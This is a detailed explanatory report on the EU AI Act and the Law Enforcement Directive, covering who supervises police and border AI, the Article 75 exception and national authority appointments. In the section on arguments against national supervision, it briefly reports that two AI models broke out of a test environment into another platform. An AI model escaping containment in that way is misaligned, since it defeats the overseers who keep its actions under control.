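# Who supervises police and border AI in Europe: national authorities and the gaps in accountability

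## What police and border AI does, and what it means to supervise it

Police forces and border guards across Europe use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast crime, pick faces out of video, search their own files and choose which travellers to question. European Union (EU) law sets rules for most of these systems but leaves most of the checking to the member states, each of which appoints the bodies that supervise its own police. EU-level supervisors mainly oversee the EU's own agencies. The EU's AI law does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It is unclear whether relying on national bodies weakens accountability, or whether accountability fails for other reasons, such as secrecy, supervisors who lack the necessary powers, or findings that nobody acts on.

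### The main uses

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. Some programs estimate the burglary risk in each neighbourhood, and commanders send patrols accordingly. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a guide to how the EU's AI Act applies to policing, describes a program that scores young suspects in detention for how likely they are to reoffend. Officers weigh the score with other information when they decide what to do next. The Act classes this score as high-risk, which brings requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The burglary forecast is not in this category because it concerns an area rather than an identifiable person, although the area's residents are the ones who encounter the extra patrols.

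Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with the faces in a database. The legal term for identifying people at a distance this way is remote biometric identification, which also covers comparisons of body data. It is live, or "real-time", when the comparison happens as people walk past, and retrospective when police search recordings or photographs afterwards.

Frankfurt police have run a live system since July 2025, according to GFF's *Large-scale AI-supported video surveillance in Frankfurt city center*. Six AI-supported cameras in the Bahnhofsviertel, the district around the main station, compare passers-by with police databases. Police are looking for missing people, victims of kidnapping or trafficking, and people who pose a terrorist threat, but the software has to scan everyone to find them. GFF, a civil liberties organisation, is suing over the cameras together with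 an advice centre for sex workers, because one of the cameras faces the centre's entrance. In October 2025 the system located a missing 16-year-old girl, which the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Helps Rescue Missing Teen in Frankfurt* (2025) records as harm prevented.

Such systems can spread quickly. In January 2026 the German federal government told parliament that the cameras its police ran at railway stations did not use AI (Bundesregierung, *Rechtsgrundlagen, Einsatzpraxis und Kontrollmechanismen polizeilicher Überwachungstechnologien*, 2026). By July parliament had approved AI cameras for stations, a decision that Schwarzbeck called unworthy of a democracy in *Einer Demokratie unwürdig* (2026).

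Retrospective searches draw less attention, but police make them routinely. German criminal investigators identified 1,833 people in 2025 through the federal police face database, up from 1,385 the year before, according to *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026). In 2025 they also received around 22,000 "investigative leads", cases where the software found someone similar but no direct hit. That is about twelve leads for every person identified.

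Data-analysis platforms link records from separate police databases so that officers can search them together. Police in the German state of Hesse use HessenDATA, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. The Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, argues that outsiders cannot see how the software connects and weights the records. It says that even a search for one person has to count as processing the data of everyone in the merged database. A federal bill (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) would give federal police the power to run automated analysis too. The government argues that police can no longer cope with the volume of data they lawfully hold.

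Face-matching technology serves two purposes at borders that are easy to confuse. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as checking a traveller's face against their passport photograph, while identification is a one-to-many search of a database to find out who someone is. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, the companion guide for borders, describes a high-risk use of identification in which cameras at a crossing point compare live images with stored biometric records and alert an officer to a match.

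Risk screening sorts travellers before or at the border. In one of the Commission's examples, a program combines a traveller's personal history, travel patterns and watch-list matches into a score, which guards use to decide whom to send for a second, closer check. Not all screening works this way. German police searched 548 million air passenger records and arrested 1,525 suspects, according to *BKA*, a report on the Federal Criminal Police Office by the technology news site heise. That is one arrest for about every 360,000 records. The interventions that heise lists were based on warrants and notices that police had already issued. A risk score can also single out a traveller whom no police force is looking for.

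### Who makes the system and who uses it

The AI Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority. A police force that buys a finished product is therefore a deployer, and the company that sold it is the provider. But a force that commissions a program from a contractor and runs it under the force's own name is both, because putting a system into use includes supplying it to oneself. HessenDATA is a Palantir product with a Hessian name, which leaves some room to argue about whether a force using it is only a deployer or also a provider.

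Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the provider must give the authority that enforces the AI Act access to its documentation and its training and test data. The authority can ask the police force for these if the force built the tool, but if the force bought it, the authority must go to the company, which may be in another country and have trade secrets to protect.

### Two laws, one for the data and one for the system

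The older of the two laws is the European Union's Law Enforcement Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016). It covers personal data that police and criminal justice authorities process to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Member states had to write the directive into national law by May 2018, so each police force must follow its own country's rules, which differ in detail.

The directive allows police to process personal data only where a law provides for it and a police task requires it. If the data is biometric and identifies a person, processing it must be strictly necessary. Police may not base a decision that seriously affects someone on software alone, unless a law authorises it and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. Each member state must have an independent data protection authority to enforce these rules, with its own staff and budget, and with members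 who take no instructions from anyone.

The directive does not cover EU agencies, which have their own data protection rules, or activities outside the scope of EU law. When police and border officers do something other than law enforcement, the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's general privacy law, applies instead, so one border post can be subject to both laws.

The AI Act covers the system itself, whether or not it handles personal data, and as a regulation it binds everyone directly. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the banned practices, which include predicting that an individual will commit a crime and live biometric identification by police in public places. The ban on crime prediction applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover the reoffending score for young detainees, because verifiable facts already tie the suspect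 to a crime. The ban on live identification has narrow exceptions, and one point in dispute in the GFF lawsuit is whether Frankfurt's cameras fall within them.

Those bans have applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems have not started. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delay for the group of uses that includes policing and borders at 16 months, which moves the start to December 2027. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists member states' delays in setting up their own supervisory arrangements among the reasons. Until December 2027, supervision depends mainly on the directive.

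### Who supervises

Most supervision happens at national level. A data protection authority enforces the directive, and a market surveillance authority enforces the AI Act. The term "market surveillance" comes from the EU's product safety system for inspecting goods on sale, which the AI Act extends to software. For police and border AI, one body may do both jobs. At EU level, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many tasks, such as large language models) and some of the systems built on them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the independent authority for the EU's own institutions and agencies, including the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex.

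### Five questions for any supervisor

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to a body that can check the explanation and impose consequences. A police force that publishes a report about its cameras has given an explanation, but if nobody can test the report or act on it, the force is not accountable in this sense. Five questions bring the definition down to cases:

1. Does the supervisor know that the system exists?
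2. Can it inspect the system?
3. Can it order a change?
4. Does the police force or border agency obey the order?
5. Can an affected person get a remedy?

Suppose a police force buys a program that compares pictures of unknown suspects with the photographs it takes of people in custody. The directive gives the data protection authority several ways to learn of it. Before the force starts any high-risk processing, it must assess the likely impact on people's rights and consult the authority. But the duty to consult applies to data that will form part of a "new filing system", and a force that runs new software over its old photographs could argue that it has not created one. The authority would then find out only by asking for the force's processing records, which the force must hand over on request.

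Inspection is easier to secure on paper. The directive entitles the authority to all the personal data that the force processes and all the information it needs for its work. The force must also keep logs that show when and why someone consulted a record and, as far as possible, who it was. Logs show how officers used the program, but not how often it picks the wrong face. To find that out, the authority needs test results, which makes the AI Act's right of access to the company's documentation and data important. The authority can get source code only if it gives reasons, shows that it needs the code to judge compliance, and has found other tests insufficient.

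Suppose the inspectors find that the program searches photographs of people whom the courts acquitted. The directive requires that the authority have "effective corrective powers" and gives warnings, orders to comply and bans as examples. National law determines which powers the authority has, and an authority that can only advise cannot make the force delete the photographs. If the authority can issue an order, the force may challenge it in court, as it should be able to. If the order stands, someone has to go back and check whether the force has obeyed it.

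An acquitted man whose photograph produced a false match can complain to the authority, sue the force and claim compensation, but only if he knows about the search. Member states may restrict what police tell people in order to protect investigations or public security. If they do, he can ask the authority to check on his behalf, but it only has to tell him that it has made the necessary checks and that he may go to court, so he may never learn what it found.

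The questions also help readers avoid reading too much into official figures. The German government reported that the federal data protection commissioner had dealt with the federal police forces in many cases between 2020 and 2025, before and after they introduced new technology, and had not formally objected to any AI application in the interior ministry's area of responsibility. On its own, the lack of objections could mean that the applications were lawful, that there were few of them, that the commissioner settled problems informally, or that she did not know where to look.

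### National, fragmented and absent supervision

Arguments about police AI in Europe often run together three situations with different causes and different cures.

Supervision is national when a body of the member state does the checking. Such a body may be strong or weak. One with full powers and enough engineers could do well on all five questions, and an EU body that cannot give orders would fail the third.

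Supervision is fragmented when several bodies are each responsible for part of it. This can happen within one country, as in Germany, where a federal commissioner supervises the federal police and separate authorities supervise the state forces. It can also happen between national and EU levels. If the force in the example sends its pictures to Europol, the national authority can follow them only until they reach the agency, where the EDPS takes over. The danger is that each supervisor finds its own part lawful without anyone examining the whole, or that each assumes another is looking.

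Supervision is absent when no body is responsible for it. A burglary forecast that uses no personal data comes close to this under EU law, because neither the directive nor the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to it. The national security exemption creates a larger gap, but it removes only supervision under the AI Act. Depending on national law, a country's parliament, courts or intelligence oversight body may still check exempt systems.

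## How the AI Act divides supervision between Brussels and the member states

Three provisions of the AI Act determine who enforces it for police and border systems. Article 74(8) assigns enforcement to national authorities, and Article 74(9) assigns it to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) when an EU body uses the system. Article 75 reserves certain systems for the AI Office, depending on who developed the model inside them. The EU rewrote Article 75 in July 2026 and added an exception for police and border authorities, but the exception's awkward wording allows three readings.

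### Rules that go by the user

For high-risk AI in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes, Article 74(8) requires each member state to appoint as supervisor either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. Governments have not all chosen the same option. Systems that forecast burglaries are not classed as high-risk, so they fall to whichever authority the country has appointed for AI in general, and that authority has few duties to enforce for them.

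Article 74(9) makes the EDPS the market surveillance authority for EU institutions and agencies. The marked-up text of the Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also includes a definition under which every reference to a market surveillance authority means the EDPS when an EU body uses an AI system. Europol and Frontex therefore have the same supervisor under the AI Act as under data protection law.

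### The rule that goes by the model

Under Article 75, if one company develops both a general-purpose AI model and a system that runs on it, the AI Office supervises the company's compliance for that system. If another company licenses the model and builds its own system, a national authority supervises that company. Companies in the same corporate group count as one.

The 2024 version of the Act already let the AI Office supervise such systems, but the 2026 version makes it "exclusively competent", which excludes national authorities. According to recital 31 of the European Union's amending regulation, the change is for coherence, because the Commission already has sole charge of the models. The AI Office's officials can now enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and demand explanations of how a system works. The Office can also impose fines, as well as daily penalties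 of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

This exclusive competence covers providers, and it covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group. A police force that buys software meets neither condition, so the national authority supervises how the force uses the system, whoever made it.

### How police and borders got an exception

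In late 2025 the Commission proposed exclusive competence with one exception, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. It made no exception for policing or borders. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, did not add one in its first compromise text in January 2026. Its *Explanatory note* (2026) lists a single new exception, for critical infrastructure.

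The note also lists changes that follow Joint Opinion 1/2026, which the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, the association of national data protection authorities, delivered on 20 January. One concerns the Commission's proposal that bodies defending fundamental rights request documents through the market surveillance authority. The compromise text made clear that these bodies keep any power they already have to ask an operator directly, so a data protection authority that is not its country's market surveillance authority can still request documents directly from the police.

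Governments then commented on a second compromise text. Several objected, for different reasons, to central supervision of public authorities (Council of the EU, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026).

The Netherlands feared that the AI Office would inspect the premises of police forces or courts. It also saw a gap, because national authorities could not step in on a suspected breach if the AI Office decided not to pursue the case. It wanted the AI Office to supervise only providers and to have no exclusive control over several fields, including law enforcement, borders and justice.

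Austria went further and asked for an exception for every high-risk system that Article 74(8) covers, and for all the Act's bans. It argued that inspecting police software gives deep insight into police work, so nobody in the inspector's chain of command should be able to use that access to interfere. In Austria's view, no EU authority could meet this condition, least of all one that is not independent of politics. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which proposes EU laws and runs EU policy.

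Poland worried that inspectors examining the AI systems of public bodies could gain access to sensitive records on millions of people, and wanted limits that would stop them identifying individuals. Germany was sceptical of further centralisation, mainly where it would displace specialised supervisors such as those for banks. Ireland asked how the AI Office's exclusive role fitted with Article 74(6), which puts national financial supervisors in charge of AI in financial services. Spain had no objection.

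Negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed a text on 6 May, and the law entered into force on 27 July. It makes four exceptions to the AI Office's supervision: AI in regulated products; critical infrastructure; systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions; and the administration of justice. The Netherlands got the limit on deployers it had sought, but neither it nor Austria got an exception for policing systems, whoever makes them. The AI Office can enforce the Act's bans against the providers it supervises.

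### Three readings of one clause

The exception for police, in Article 75(1)(a)(iii), covers only systems "provided by" law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions. The provider of a commercial product is the company that sells it, so the exception does not cover a product that police merely buy.

The text then adds a condition, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". Article 74(6) covers banks, insurers and other financial institutions, so no police system can fall under it. How the exception affects police depends on what the condition qualifies.

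| Reading | Result for a police force that provides its own system |
|---|---|
| The condition applies to all three groups | The exception never covers police or border authorities |
| The condition applies only to financial institutions | The exception always covers police and border authorities |
| The drafters left out a reference to Article 74(8) | The exception covers police and border authorities, but only for high-risk systems |

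The punctuation of the published law favours the reading that excludes the police, because the comma before "insofar" suggests that the condition governs the whole list. The agreed text, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), has no such comma, so the condition directly follows "financial institutions" and seems to apply only to them. The lawyers who edit a text between agreement and publication are not supposed to change its substance.

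The most convincing reading applies the condition only to financial institutions. The alternative makes the mention of police and border authorities pointless, and courts avoid interpretations that leave words without effect. The narrower reading also fits recital 31, which explains the exceptions by the need to leave existing specialised supervision in place.

The idea of a missing reference is a guess, but the negotiations make it plausible. Austria had asked for an exception that referred to Article 74(8), and Ireland had asked about Article 74(6), so the final clause may have merged the two concerns and kept only one reference. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle this, and it would compare the law's language versions, which are all equally authentic.

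### A force that buys an assistant

Suppose a police force subscribes to a chat assistant that detectives use to search and summarise case files, and the company that sells the assistant also developed the model it runs on. The AI Office then supervises the company, and the exception does not apply because the police are not the provider. The national authority supervises the police force.

If the national authority discovers that the assistant invents details in its summaries, it can look into whether the force has met its own duties, such as having trained people oversee the software, but it cannot order the company to repair the product. It must send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. If the AI Office refuses, it must explain why, but the national authority still cannot enforce the Act against the company. The new procedure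 shortens the wait for an answer but does not close the gap that the Dutch described.

National authorities still have considerable leverage. The AI Act leaves the Law Enforcement Directive untouched, so a data protection authority that has the power to ban unlawful processing can stop the police force from putting personal data into the assistant. The company may worry more about losing the force as a customer than about a letter from Brussels.

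The result changes if the force uses the assistant for a high-risk purpose its maker did not intend, such as judging how reliable a piece of evidence is. Under Article 25, whoever turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider, so the force would be the provider of the system while the company remained the provider of the model. Because the system and the model would have different providers, Article 75 would not apply, and the national authority would supervise the force as both provider and deployer. The company would have to give the force documentation and technical help, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

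### A force that builds its own tool

A force that builds a tool will probably start from a model that someone else developed. It is then the provider of the system but not of the model, so Article 75 does not apply. The national authority supervises the system, and nobody needs to interpret the disputed clause.

The clause matters only if a police force or border authority also develops its own general-purpose model, which Austria called possible, even likely. If the condition applies only to financial institutions, the national authority would remain in charge. If it applies to everyone, the AI Office would supervise the force as both provider and deployer, because the Office is responsible for deployers that are also the provider.

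The inspection would then fall under Article 75(1c), which requires the national market surveillance authority to assist the AI Office when the Office needs access to a public body's data or AI system while investigating or enforcing the Act in a member state. The same rule applies when the AI Office investigates a company and needs to see how its product works inside a police force. Poland had asked for such action to take place "in cooperation with" national authorities. The final wording gives those authorities a weaker role, because a duty to assist gives them neither a veto nor a say in what the inspectors look for. The national authority would still have some influence in practice, since the AI Office can ask it to carry out the inspection under national law.

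### Frontex buys the same assistant

If Frontex buys the assistant, Article 74(9) puts the EDPS in charge of the agency's use of it. It is less clear who supervises the company that sells it, because that article makes the EDPS the authority for the agencies, not for their suppliers. According to recital 31, the AI Office's exclusive competence does not extend to systems that EU bodies use and the EDPS supervises. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and the list of exceptions in Article 75 does not mention EU bodies. If the product were faulty, the EDPS could tell Frontex to stop using it, but both the EDPS and the AI Office might have grounds to say that the other should deal with the company.

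The same company may sell the same assistant to a national border guard. The AI Office then supervises the company for that sale, and the national authority supervises the border guard. One product at one border crossing could therefore have three supervisors, each seeing a different part of the evidence. They must cooperate, but none is responsible for the whole.

### Arguments for keeping supervision national

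Governments base their legal case on two treaty articles. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect essential state functions, including maintaining law and order, and provides that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 72 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that the EU's powers over justice and home affairs do not affect national responsibility for law and order and internal security.

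These articles support national control of policing, so they are a stronger argument for national supervision of the authorities that use AI than of the companies that sell it. In 2020 the Court of Justice refused to treat Article 72 as a general licence to disregard EU law, when Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic relied on it to avoid taking in asylum seekers. An inspector who tests whether a face-matching program works is also not directing the police. The 2026 amendment rests on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, which ordinarily covers a program sold in 27 countries.

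Austria's argument about independence is stronger. Data protection authorities may not take instructions from anyone, whereas the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has its own policies on migration and security. This is a good reason not to have the AI Office inspect the police, but it doesn't rule out EU-level supervision, because the EDPS is an EU body and is independent.

There is also a practical argument for national supervision, since the AI Office's powers suit software companies better than police forces. If someone obstructs an AI Office inspection, the national authority must help and may call in the police, which would be awkward if the police were the ones being inspected. Penalties that grow with turnover do not suit a public body either. National authorities already have powers that national law has adapted to the police. Some of these powers are weak, though,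 and because national law sets them, the government that runs the police can leave them weak.

National supervisors also know the local rules. Whether a police search is lawful depends on national police law, and in Germany on the law of the particular state. An official in Brussels would need a long time to learn these laws. But knowing police law does not help measure how often a facial recognition program picks the wrong face, and the same tests for that would work in every country.

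The remaining argument for national supervision is that a police force or a citizen can challenge a national authority's decision in a local court and in the local language. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of an AI Office decision. A national judge who authorises an AI Office inspection may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. The advantage of local courts depends on the national authority making decisions, since a court has little to review if the authority never opens a case.

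### Arguments against, and the replies

Critics of national supervision point first to uneven enforcement. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the single point of contact through which others can reach their authorities. By March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. The missing contact points matter for the police assistant because a national authority has to send its request to the AI Office through one. Penalties may differ too, since each member state sets its own within the Act's limits.

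Central supervision has its own shortages. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers over models were about to start, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission has since faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Moving supervision to Brussels also does not guarantee that the supervisor knows about incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The AI Office's enforcement powers began only in August, so the episode does not show how well it uses them.

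Uneven enforcement matters less when an AI product is faulty than when it is misused. A national authority that restricts a product must inform the others. If neither they nor the Commission objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified and the other countries must act on the product too. No similar rule requires police in one country to stop a practice that an authority has forbidden in another.

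The other main objection is that national supervisors are too close to the police they oversee. The state that runs the police also pays the supervisor and writes the law that sets its powers, and officials in a small country may know each other well. The law answers this with guarantees of independence, but their strength depends on how supervisors are appointed and funded. A more distant supervisor has a different problem, because an inspector who rarely visits a police force depends more on what the force chooses to show. Brussels is not neutral on borders either, because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which proposes the laws that create the EU's border databases.

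Both sets of arguments support supervising the product separately from its use. National supervisors are better placed to check what police do, while one well-staffed body could test a product once for everybody. Article 75 comes close to this division, but only for products whose maker also developed the general-purpose model they run on. Germany objected during the negotiations that responsibility would depend on who developed the model rather than on how much risk the system posed. Most face-matching and risk-scoring software does not run on a general-purpose model, so national authorities will have to test it themselves, however few engineers they have.

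### What applies when

The Act takes effect in stages, and the 2026 amendment moved several of them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first bans, including those on crime prediction from profiling alone and on most live biometric identification by police |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to appoint their authorities |
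| 2 August 2026 | Market surveillance powers, including the new Article 75; transparency duties; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, including biometrics, policing and borders |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
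| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, a national market surveillance authority can enforce the bans against a police force if the government has appointed such an authority. For example, it could examine whether a live camera system stays within the permitted exceptions. It cannot penalise a force for poor accuracy, missing human oversight or inadequate records until those duties start in December 2027. Its right to see technical documentation is of limited use because the duty to write that documentation has not started either. The AI Office can already demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines. For everything else that police do with AI, the Law Enforcement Directive remains the main tool.

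Some police systems will remain outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. Under Article 111(2), a system that was on the market or in service before that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the first copy of a type was sold. If a company sells the first copy of a face-matching program in November 2027, a police force can buy another copy in 2029, and the high-risk duties will not yet apply to it as long as the design is the same. What counts as a significant change will matter a great deal for software that its makers update every few weeks.

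For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, when providers and deployers must comply whether or not the design has changed. A separate deadline at the end of 2030 applies to AI in the EU's large border databases. The amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties but kept the August 2030 date, so the grace period for older police systems now lasts 32 months instead of the original four years. The bans apply to both old and new systems throughout.

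## Which national authorities were chosen, and how independent they are

The AI Act sets a stricter standard of independence for the authorities that supervise police and border AI than for most other supervisors. Most governments missed the deadline for appointing their authorities, and some of those that have made appointments chose bodies that probably don't meet the standard.

### What the AI Act requires

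Under Article 74(8), governments can choose either their data protection authority or "any other authority designated pursuant to the same conditions" (quoted in Pinto's *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, 2025). Those conditions are in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive.

The four articles require each authority to be completely independent and free from instructions. Its members need relevant experience, particularly in data protection. They serve for at least four years, and the state can remove them early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The authority must choose its own staff, who answer only to its members, and it must have its own public annual budget. The state must give it enough people, money and equipment, so a severe shortage of engineers could breach the directive.

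The Act sets a lower standard of independence for authorities that supervise AI outside policing and border control. They must work independently, impartially and without bias, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how countries implement the Act. This wording allows a government to choose an agency that reports to a minister as its lead authority, as long as it names a more independent body for police and borders.

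### What the Court of Justice means by complete independence

The phrase "complete independence" comes from the EU's 1995 data protection directive, and the Court of Justice interpreted it in three cases that the Commission brought against member states.

In the German case (C-518/07, decided in 2010), state governments oversaw the authorities that checked how private companies handled data. Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies, but the Court required freedom from any outside influence, direct or indirect, including the state's. The risk of political influence was enough to breach this requirement, without proof that a government had interfered, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to suit its overseer. The Court considered such independence compatible with democratic control, since parliament or the government may still appoint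 the authorities' leaders and parliament may require reports.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2012 (C-614/10) that Austria's data protection commission was not independent enough, even though by law it took no instructions. The official who ran its daily business was an employee of the Federal Chancellery, where superiors could influence the official's career. The commission's office staff also belonged to the Chancellery, and the chancellor had the right to ask about any aspect of its work.

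Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority and ended the commissioner's six-year term early. In 2014 the Court of Justice accepted that a state may reorganise its supervision, but ruled that it may not cut short a serving commissioner's term to do so (C-288/12). If governments could do that, every commissioner would have a reason to avoid displeasing them.

All three judgments depend on what a government could do to a supervisor, so a supervisor can fail the independence test even if no government has ever put pressure on it.

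### How many countries have appointed anyone

Pinto found that only Denmark and Lithuania had appointed their authorities in law by the deadline of 2 August 2025. A week before that, 21 of the 27 member states had not yet sent an implementing law to parliament, and 13 had not announced whom they would choose. The delays had ordinary causes, such as slow parliaments, a German election and French disputes over how to divide powers among authorities.

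By 17 June 2026, the number of countries that had appointed all their authorities had risen to nine, according to the Future of Life Institute: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve more had only a bill, an announcement or some of their authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed none. Germany passed its law in July, so the total is at least ten as of December 2026. Poland may have followed, since the lower house of its parliament approved a bill in June. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against governments that have not appointed an authority.

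The institute counts a country as complete once it has named a market surveillance authority and a body to approve the firms that certify AI products. Neither has to supervise the police, so the totals give little information about policing, even in the countries that have acted.

### Who supervises police and border systems

In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board recommended that governments have their data protection authorities supervise high-risk AI, citing their independence and experience. Nine of the 14 national plans that Pinto examined a year later gave these authorities a role. The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland left them out.

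The table lists the lead authority and the body responsible for police and border systems in each of seven countries. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from Article 74(8) and each authority's existing duties.

| Country | Legal status | Lead authority | Police and border systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Law of July 2026 | Federal Network Agency | A chamber inside the agency for federal police; authorities that the states choose for state police |
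| Hungary | Decree of 2025 | Minister for Enterprise Development | The minister, unless another act names someone else |
| Italy | Law of 2025 | National Cybersecurity Agency | The same agency, unless another act names someone else |
| Denmark | Law of 2025 | Agency for Digital Government | Probably the data protection authority |
| Ireland | Regulations of 2025 | Enterprise minister as contact point, until a planned AI Office takes over | Probably the Data Protection Commission |
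| France | Bill | Competition and consumer directorate | Probably the data protection authority, CNIL |
| Netherlands | Draft of April 2026 | Data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate | Probably the data protection authority |

Hungary is the clearest failure of independence, because its supervisor is a minister in the government that runs the police. In 2025 that government extended police facial recognition to minor offences. Hungary's data protection authority would be a suitable supervisor. It is already on the Commission's list of bodies that protect fundamental rights, which lets it request documents about an AI system but not enforce the AI Act.

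Italy's cybersecurity agency is better equipped than a minister to examine software, but it is hardly more independent, because the prime minister appoints its director and can dismiss them. Under the German judgment, even a risk of political influence is unacceptable, and the power to dismiss creates that risk. Italian police do still have an independent supervisor in the data protection authority, which supervises police data under the directive.

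Denmark named three authorities: the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the body that administers the courts. The Future of Life Institute records a Danish law in force since 2 August 2025, so the authorities had their legal powers in August 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed no Danish contact point in April 2026, but it covers only contact points that governments have reported, and it also left Hungary blank although Hungary had issued its decree. Neither source shows whether the Danish authorities had used their powers against the police. They had little to enforce, because Denmark's opt-out from EU police cooperation exempts it from the ban on live biometric identification and some other bans on police AI.

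Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies, including the Data Protection Commission, which already supervises the police under the directive. The French plan involves 17 market surveillance authorities, often with two or three sharing a field, and makes CNIL responsible for 15 areas of use. The Dutch draft names ten authorities. All three countries can satisfy Article 74(8) by having the data protection authority supervise police systems, but the French and Dutch plans are not binding until their parliaments pass them.

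### Germany's chamber

Germany created a new body to supervise police and border AI. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) sets up a three-member chamber inside the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways. The agency's president chairs the chamber, and its vice-presidents are the other members. They take no instructions when they act as the chamber, and staff answer only to them when working for it. The chamber reports to the federal parliament every year, and its first report, covering 2026, is due by the end of March 2027.

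The chamber supervises federal bodies such as the federal police but not the police forces of the 16 states, because the German constitution does not let a federal agency supervise state authorities. Frankfurt's cameras and HessenDATA both belong to the police of Hesse, so Hesse must name an authority to supervise them, and that authority must also meet the independence conditions. Germany could have 17 authorities enforcing the AI Act against its police. A coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency can advise the state authorities but cannot decide for them.

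Not all the states wanted this job. The Bundesrat, the chamber of parliament that represents them, had passed a resolution asking for enforcement mainly at EU or federal level, and the federal government replied in March (Bundesregierung, 2026). The Bundesrat also proposed letting states transfer the task to a federal authority by treaty. The government promised to consider this, but the final law does not include it.

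#### Does the task belong to the data protection authorities?

The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, argued in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) that the second option in Article 74(8) of the AI Act covers only countries where a separate independent authority already enforces the Law Enforcement Directive. Recital 159 refers to the powers that the directive has conferred on these authorities, and the DSK took the past tense to mean authorities that already have them. It also pointed out that data protection authorities would go on supervising the same systems under the directive, so a second supervisor would create the duplication that the government wanted to avoid.

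The German government (Bundesregierung) gave its reasons in the bill behind the law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The government argued that splitting the work would leave companies and public bodies unsure whom to ask, and that two authorities might interpret the Act differently. It added that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of regulating products. It also expected a shortage of AI specialists, for whom several authorities would compete.

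The government has the better argument on the wording. The first option already covers any authority that supervises the police under the directive, so the second would add nothing if the DSK's reading were right. A recital also cannot remove a choice that the article offers.

The government's policy reasons are weaker. Two supervisors will examine police AI anyway, since the directive still applies, and the state authorities may also interpret the Act in their own ways. The shortage of specialists is real, but the law already requires the coordination centre to lend expertise to any market surveillance authority that asks, so the federal data protection commissioner could have borrowed the same engineers if she had received the task.

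The commissioner asked for less than the DSK had. In the BfDI's *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), she called the remark about product regulation a problematic generalisation and noted that the AI Act takes the independence of data protection authorities as its standard for the most sensitive uses. She did not ask to take on the task herself, but she asked for a legal duty to consult data protection authorities in complex cases, and for guidelines from them that would bind the other supervisors on data protection questions. The final law requires supervisors to involve the data protection authorities where their responsibilities overlap, but has no provision for binding guidelines.

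#### Is the chamber independent enough?

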